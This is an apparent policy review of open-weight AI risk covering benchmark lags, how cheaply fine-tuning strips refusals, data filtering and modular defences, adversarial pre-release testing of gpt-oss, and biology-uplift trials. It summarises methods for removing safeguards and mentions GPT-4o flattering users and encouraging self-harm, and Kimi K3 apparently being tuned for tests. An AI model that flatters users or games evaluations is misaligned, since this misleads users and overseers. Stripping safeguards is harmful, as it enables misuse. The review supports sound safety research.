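Open models are further behind on other measurements of hacking ability. In October, Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the lag as six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

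In a joint British and American assessment of cyber capabilities in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By Raschka's general measure, K3 was only about three months behind. The assessment included ExploitBench, a demanding test that gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

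### Why the estimates differ

AISI and Epoch differ partly because AISI compares release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was out by August 21, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed what people were using it for. Counting from its release would shorten Epoch's lag by at least eight weeks and bring it within AISI's range.

The choice of test makes a larger difference. Across 17 sets of tests, open models in 2026 were about four to six months behind closed models where the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it.

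The most likely explanation is that open models' builders train more heavily for public tests, or let some of the questions slip into the training data. Epoch AI suspects the same, so it thinks its own estimate is too low. If so, the lag on ordinary work could be longer than the lag on public tests.

Private tests have their own problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The questions are not always secret, either. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which may have raised closed models' scores. Eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long, but private and public tests differ enough that the shorter figures from public tests probably understate open models' lag.

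The gap also seems wider on long tasks, as it was on AISI's ranges. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that open models can look strong but generalise less well to new problems. He saw signs that Kimi K3 had been tuned for tests. Anthropic sells closed models, but AISI's results are consistent with his suggestion. AISI is more cautious, since a model that fails a long attack may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of its plan.

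Comparisons over several years are harder still. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of tests for all models, because each test suits the models of a particular era. Once open and closed models both score close to 100% on an old test, it shows no gap, even if one is much better at harder work. This is one reason to be wary of claims that open models are steadily catching up or falling behind. Another is that AISI's hacking results show a narrower gap than in 2025, while the gap on private tests has grown since DeepSeek-R1.

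### Models that nobody outside has seen

Nearly all these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes available to customers or testers, but its builder has had it for longer. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026, and to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart. An estimate that counts from the public release leaves out the 13 days when the partners already had the model, as well as the time Google had it before them.

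Closed builders sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public test results. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best closed model in existence and the best open-weight one is therefore longer than the published figures, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

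The published figures also measure only how old closed models were when open ones recently matched them. Someone preparing to defend against an attack wants to know how long it will take for an open model to match today's best closed one. That may take longer than last year's average if closed models have just made an unusually large jump, or it could take much less time if a builder decides to publish a strong unreleased model.

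The extra months of secrecy help defenders only if the builder shares the model with them or warns them about it. A hospital cannot prepare for an ability it has not heard of, so it can start only after the announcement, even if the builder has had the model for months.

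## Do safeguards survive once a model can be downloaded?

Most safeguards do not survive a download. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and a new owner can remove them at little cost. Builders have had more success leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, which makes it slower and more expensive to add later, although the evidence so far comes from small models and a few subjects.

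### Which safeguards need the builder

| Safeguard | What the builder does with a closed model | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to turn down harmful requests | The refusals stay in the weights until somebody trains them away |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate programs that screen requests and answers | They work only if the person running the model wants them |
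| Monitoring | Looks for patterns of abuse across many requests | It ends, except where a hosting company watches its own customers |
| Account bans | Cuts off people who break the rules | There is no account to ban |
| Recall | Withdraws a faulty version or replaces it | Existing copies keep working |

Whether a model runs with a filter depends on who hosts it, even when the weights are the same. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, and on another company's service, which had none. A builder can publish a filter with the weights, which helps honest developers prevent accidents, but anyone else can switch it off.

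The ability to recall a model matters most when its builder discovers a fault after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

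### Why further training undoes refusals

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It makes the model more likely to refuse requests that look harmful, but the knowledge needed to answer them usually stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Further training can make refusals unlikely again, and it takes far less data than teaching a new subject because it only has to change how the model responds.

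A model can also lose its safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may not be thinking about refusals, but the training changes the weights that produce them, and nothing in the records reinforces refusing.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). For each combination, they kept the most harmful result among the settings that cost the model no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant but incompetent model poses little threat. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five versions that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

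Most of those models were small, with up to eight billion parameters. Two secondhand accounts describe an independent evaluation of a large model, Kimi K2.5, from April 2026. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* puts the cost of retraining it at under $500 of compute. According to *Kimi K2.5*, about ten hours of work cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% without destroying its abilities.

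Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to remove the refusals themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face offers thousands of "uncensored" models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Some models have few refusals to begin with. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 helped testers with offensive hacking "without pushback".

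### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge is still in the model, a builder can try to leave that knowledge out of its training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without biology material that might help someone make a weapon.

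The filter had two stages. The first looked for technical terms taken from a collection of 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The second stage used a small language model to select which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document flagged by the first, about 8% of the pretraining data.

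The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

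The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance, whereas defences added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the defences added after pretraining.

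The attack's ten thousand steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Even at $9 an hour per chip, the price of renting the newer B300, that comes to about $300, so an attacker could afford to continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The harmless test questions and documents they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and collecting dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

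A user can also get around the filter without any retraining, by giving the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it was given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

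How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little for someone who can find the right paper, since that person can read it without the model. But many models can now search the web. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model with web access less useful to an attacker, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

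Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Detailed facts about dangerous viruses appear in a small share of documents, which a builder can remove without much loss. Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary programming and protecting computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking, although Moonshot says it had cut hacking data. The model might have done even better with the data, but the cut did not prevent the public from getting that ability.

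### Training a model to resist retraining

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. One method simulates an attack during training. It retrains a copy of the model to be harmful, checks how well this worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Other methods scramble the internal signals that a harmful request produces, as circuit breaking does.

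The results have mostly been disappointing. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One reason these defences fail is that developers can train against only a few of the many kinds of attack an attacker could choose.

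Casper and colleagues suggest that resistance might go deeper if builders started on it during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) tries this by training a model to be worse at a chosen subject, medicine, while it learns everything else. This made medicine harder to relearn, and it worked better when combined with filtering. However, the model in that comparison had only 113 million parameters, and a larger one might have room to learn the subject anyway.

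No safeguard can make a downloadable model permanently safe, because enough training on enough data can undo it. Safeguards can only increase the amount of training and data needed to remove them.

### Removable modules

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers who need it. A builder could train a second model for them, but would have to pay for another training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio, offers a cheaper solution, which is to train one model with removable parts.

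Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. For an input x, the layer computes:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + … + m₄ · module₄(x)

Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only half the time, so knowledge of virology collects mostly in the module. The builder can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it for approved users of a hosted version. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of modules switched on or off.

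The team scores what a model has lost by finding how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on the subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model has lost nothing, and 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. In a small trial with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on. It scored 0.61 on one topic whose module was off, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without those stories. Scores stay above zero because a model that has learned English can predict much of any story.

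The modules have a particular advantage when labels are missing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at large scale a critical problem for filtering, since any material that isn't recognised stays in the training data. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, the score on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules. Apparently, a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

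The method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. But Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the largest model tested. The team tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they say a stronger attacker should expect to recover some of the ability. They did not test the effect of the builder later training the model to follow instructions and refuse requests, which could blur the separation between core and modules.

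### Testing the version an attacker could make

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, so its behaviour at release is a poor measure of its danger. The builder needs to know what a skilled, well-funded user could get it to do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-120b's safeguards would survive before it released the model. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars for compute, but without the means to build such a model from scratch, and they trained the model as that attacker would. They rewarded it for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They gave one version extra training in biology with a web browser, and another extra training in hacking on 264 practice challenges.

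One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the experts. Testing the retrained version was necessary because the release version's score revealed nothing about this ability.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the in-house biology tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On outside tests it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The hacking version improved little and could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, the point at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI concluded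 that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger, and released it.

The tests may have understated or overstated the risk added by releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's training data and tools were limited, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. But OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what people could already do without gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model with its rivals also has a weakness. If each new open-weight model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes because the added risk is small, yet after ten releases the public has a model that nobody would have approved in one step. Builders therefore need a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison.

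Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, combines the two. Concordia AI is a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai publishes the open-weight GLM models. They recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced user could extract from it, and setting stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. They then sort models into three zones:

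- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards or retrains the model for harm, so the builder may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing in stages or giving access only to approved researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, such as serious help with biological weapons, and the builder suspends the release.

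The framework treats expert attackers as relevant to everyone's risk, because one expert can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. But it assigns zones by overall judgement, not a formula, so a builder that wants to publish could persuade itself that its model is in the green zone.

As a partial remedy, Zhang (2026) suggests in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the builder describe the attacker it has in mind before testing, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Outsiders could then see whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or from assuming a weak attacker. Although a demanding test can reveal that a model is dangerous, failing to find a danger does not prove that none exists.

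Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose builder had published the results of hostile retraining before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues.

### Who decides how the model behaves

Builders also want their models to have a certain character, such as being honest and treating users decently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes gpt-oss's personality to the training after pretraining, when OpenAI also taught the model to refuse. Tampering research has mostly measured refusals, so it is less certain how easily someone can retrain other traits. But if character is also a thin layer on top of what the model learned earlier, it should be about as easy to change as refusals.

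Filtering the training data probably would not protect a model's character. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as following a set of principles or being rude, which requires no special facts. They found that models another team had trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt. By contrast, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering might shape character too, but only as a hypothesis.

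A builder that publishes weights therefore chooses only how its model behaves at first. Most users will probably keep that behaviour, since ordinary people do not modify weights. But others can change it, and if an open-weight model encouraged self-harm, as GPT-4o did, the builder could only publish a better version and hope that people switched. By the test set out earlier for this aim, the builder has lost the power to correct its model. Nobody knows whether altered copies are widely used, however, because nobody can count their users.

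Losing that control can have benefits. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 and published an "uncensored" version, which answers questions about subjects the Chinese government suppresses. Other users adapt models to languages that builders neglect, or to security work that refusals would block. OpenAI calls the freedom to modify open models one of their most useful properties. A safeguard that prevented all retraining would also prevent these uses.

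Closed models' safeguards also fail. People trick hosted models into answering forbidden requests, or split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Some builders sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers can use it to weaken refusals. In tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get out of the closed model by such tricks. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that others can use even a closed model's harmless answers to train harmful abilities into a different model.

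When someone gets past a closed model's safeguards, the builder can block the trick that worked and ban the account, so the next attacker has to find a new trick. With an open-weight model, one person's success lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. But the builder of a closed model has this advantage only if it notices the attack. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that closed models' safeguards fail too, but don't give figures for how often, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is in practice.

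## How does harm grow as more people get access?

The harm from misuse depends on how many people can use a model, how many of them want to do harm, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does. Common harms, such as faked sexual images, grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. Wider access also makes a rare catastrophe more likely, and there may be no smaller disaster first as a warning. Downloadable models have clearly made sexual deepfakes easier to produce. In biology, controlled trials have found that AI helps beginners a great deal with questions on a screen but much less with laboratory work.

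### Four factors

Let N be the number of people with access, s the share who intend harm, p the chance that one of them succeeds, and D the damage per success. Then:

expected damage = N × s × p × D

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × s)

The second formula uses the probability that every attacker fails. Each attacker fails with probability 1 − p, so if their attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p) raised to the power of the number of attackers.

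Suppose ten million people can use a model, and one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to cause a catastrophe. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten fail is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 100 million users that chance would be about 63%, and with a billion at least one success would be close to certain.

| Factor | What publishing the weights does | What can lower it |
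|---|---|---|
| People with access (N) | Raises it permanently | Identity checks, lists of approved users |
| Share who intend harm (s) | May raise it, if people banned from hosted services switch to the download | Account bans, policing |
| Chance of success (p) | Raises it if the model helps more than existing tools do | Refusals, filters, leaving out dangerous knowledge, controls on laboratory supplies |
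| Damage per success (D) | Changes little, unless the model helps plan a bigger attack | Vaccines, backups, fast removal of images |

Publishing a model that a billion people already use through a chat window may hardly change N. It mainly raises p, because users can now remove the refusals and nobody is watching for abuse. If a model leaks to a single terrorist group, N rises by only a handful of people, but all of them intend harm and may be unusually skilled.

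The formula leaves out two things that matter for open weights. First, attackers are not independent, since one expert who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result raises everyone else's chance of success. Second, downloaded copies last, so the risk adds up over time. If the 10% in the example were the risk for one year, the risk over ten years would be 63%.

### Common harms and rare ones

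Now suppose that one in a thousand of the same ten million users wants to commit fraud, and that each has a 10% chance of success. That makes 10,000 would-be fraudsters and about 1,000 successful frauds. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of frauds. Victims complain and banks notice patterns, so people can see within months whether a new defence is working.

The catastrophe in the first example gives people much less to learn from. If the risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of three years passing without a catastrophe. Such a period is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and the catastrophe itself could be the first clear evidence that it isn't.

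A safeguard that works well enough against fraud may not be enough against catastrophe. One that stops nine attempts in ten would cut the frauds from 1,000 to 100, which most people would call a success. It would also cut the risk of catastrophe from about 10% to 1%, but if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a 1% risk still amounts to a million deaths on average.

### The vulnerable world argument

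The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its extreme case in a 2019 paper. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn and asked whether one might be black, meaning an invention that destroys civilisation by default. His main example is "easy nukes", a technology that would let small groups cause mass destruction, like the atomic bomb made from car parts that Alexander imagined.

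Bostrom's hypothesis, quoted in the online summary *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. According to another summary, *Civilizational Vulnerabilities*, he defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

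The danger comes from three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting in secret, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary enormously. For any action, however immoral or self-defeating, Bostrom expects "some residual fraction of humans" to take it, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. This means that s in the formula above is never zero. If it were only one in a billion, that would be eight people worldwide, who could cause catastrophic harm with a technology that was destructive and easy enough to use.

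The most contested assumption is that technology is heading that way. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted it in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, and warned against relying too heavily on governance as the cure. Nuclear weapons have so far required materials that only states can produce.

Bostrom's conclusions are also more conditional than many critics suggest. According to a comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological "black ball" that would let one person kill billions. His argument therefore supports restricting a particular AI model only if the model makes such an attack noticeably easier.

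### Marginal risk, and the case of sexual deepfakes

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, into a six-step method. One of the cases they worked through was the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent:

1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
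2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 users of a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which ran on cruder technology, had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Online platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, others need little skill to use it. A closed service can block such requests, but users of a downloaded model can easily get around the same restrictions.
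5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Authorities and platforms can still act against the images and against models tuned to produce them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Images can circulate through encrypted or anonymous channels, and old models will stay in use even if new ones are safer.

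Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk, citing several incidents that clearly harmed victims. Victims may suffer lasting psychological damage, and some offenders use the images for extortion. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that AI-made images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

Nobody knows how much of this material there is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries, describes such misuse as well documented but notes that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. So there is good evidence that downloadable models make the harm easier to commit, but not enough to estimate how many more victims there have been as a result.

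Kapoor and colleagues used the same method to assess the automated discovery of software flaws, but there they judged the marginal risk low. That was in early 2024, long before open models became as good at hacking as they are now.

The answer also depends on whether a builder compares its open model with a search engine, with open models that are already public, or with a hosted version of the same model, whose safeguards can also fail.

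They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Small increases that add up

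Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

In the invented example, suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth. The first raises it from 1% to 1.1%, and hardly anyone would block a release over that increase. After ten such releases, the attacker's chance is 2.6%, and the risk of at least one catastrophe has risen from about 10% to 23%.

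Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, released in November 2026, and compares it with 12 other open models. One test covers practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Biologists who answered questions in their own specialities had a median score below 31%. Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, but four others scored at least 60%. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which its framework defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

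By that standard, the rating is reasonable. But the same result would have looked far more serious compared with what people could download two years earlier. A builder could catch such gradual increases by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a chosen year.

Comparing models on release day also does not settle how much harm can follow later, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* shows using DeepSeek-R1. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past a model's refusals.

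### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

The best evidence on p for biological misuse comes from trials that give some people AI and others only the internet. The difference between the groups is called uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

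The tasks simulated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

AI did help with some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

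The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. The researchers planned it assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

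That range is wide enough to matter for a rare catastrophe. If each of the ten attackers in the invented example had a 1% chance of success without AI, a 1.4-fold increase in that chance would raise the risk that at least one succeeds from about 10% to 13%, and a 2.62-fold increase would raise it to 23%. This is only an illustration, since success at a laboratory exercise is very different from success at an attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

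AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult questions and computer exercises from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

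Much of that gain may have come from people passing on the AI's answers, since the models often scored higher on their own than the beginners who were using them. The result still matters because someone who knows no biology can now get expert-level answers. The participants used mostly closed models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. For knowledge of this kind, losing those safeguards by publishing a model's weights might therefore add less risk than expected.

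### Trials of attack planning

An attacker would also have to plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release trial of an Amazon model in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

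The researchers counted an improvement as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale. The 139 biology participants showed no material improvement, even though experts judged that 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans contained expert-quality instructions. Only the radiological plans improved materially. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and a follow-up trial found no material improvement. An open-weight release would have included the retraining but not the filters.

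Reflection AI's trial for Beam was much smaller. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros suggest that most beginners could not produce a useful plan in five hours with either model. But everyone in the trial used AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped, only how a new open model compared with one that was already public.

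### What the biology trials leave open

Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 AI could give beginners a great deal of biological knowledge but only modest help with practical work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reaches a similar view and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and are better at spotting wrong answers. Hong and colleagues chose people with little experience, so their result may understate how much AI would help someone with that training.

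The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and anyone can now download stronger ones. Practical skill may also become less of a barrier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes systems that use smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory workers, and cites researchers who report that current models can guide users through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. None of the work it reviews shows AI guiding someone through the whole process of making a weapon.

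The evidence therefore shows neither that AI has made a biological catastrophe likely nor that the latest open-weight models are safe to publish. We would learn more from a new laboratory trial with current models and some participants who have studied biology than from further written tests. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

### How much evidence should a restriction need?

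Critics of restrictions think uncertainty like this should favour release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that many proposals to limit open models rest on speculation. It proposes that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence meets a minimum standard of confidence and less burdensome remedies would not work. It would also give a measured 10% risk more weight than a guessed one.

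This position still allows for testing. The commentary accepts that governments might require outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the builder's decision. It also notes that there are other places to stop an attack besides the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can screen their customers. Restrictions also have a drawback, because if the best models are all closed, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies whose systems they cannot inspect or adapt.

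The main reply is that publication cannot be undone, which the commentary concedes may be true. A builder that keeps a safe model closed by mistake delays its benefits but can publish it later, while one that publishes a dangerous model by mistake has no later remedy. Waiting for strong evidence is reasonable when a decision can be reversed, but here the evidence may arrive too late to act on.

Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Better testing may not resolve the dilemma. According to Zhang's June 2026 study of attacker profiles, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state weapons programmes, even after extensive tests. If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous or safe, the outcome depends on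 who has the burden of proof.

The fact that a release can't be undone is a strong reason to delay it but a weak reason to ban it permanently. No test will prove a model completely safe, so requiring proof would block every release. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if people die of a disease when an earlier discovery would have saved them. And where another builder is likely to publish a similar model within months, withholding one's own delays access only by those months.

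The critics' standard works better for common harms than for catastrophes. With sexual deepfakes, evidence builds up as the harm occurs, and there is already enough to justify action against people who make and share them. Demanding the same kind of evidence for an engineered pandemic would mean waiting for one to happen. A workable standard for catastrophes would have to accept indirect evidence, such as a laboratory trial in which people with AI clearly outperform people without it. Trials so far have not shown this for the whole process of making a virus, but the largest was too small to rule this out.

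## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a powerful model helps both attackers and defenders. Defenders gain most where they can copy one fix to everyone, as with software, and least where they have to manufacture protection and deliver it to each person, as with a new virus. Even in software, a fix protects only those who install it, and in late 2026 attackers were putting AI to use faster than many of their targets.

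Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They first applied it to armies trying to capture territory, and others have since applied it to hacking. The balance depends on who is attacking whom, so the same AI model can give the advantage to defenders at a large bank and to attackers at a small hospital.

### When publishing helps defenders

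Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse prevents more harm than it causes. They were writing about AI research generally, soon after the dispute over GPT-2, and they treated a model's weights as one of several things a researcher can publish. Most of their framework comes down to three questions:

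- Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? If they could discover it themselves or learn it from other criminals, publishing it adds little.
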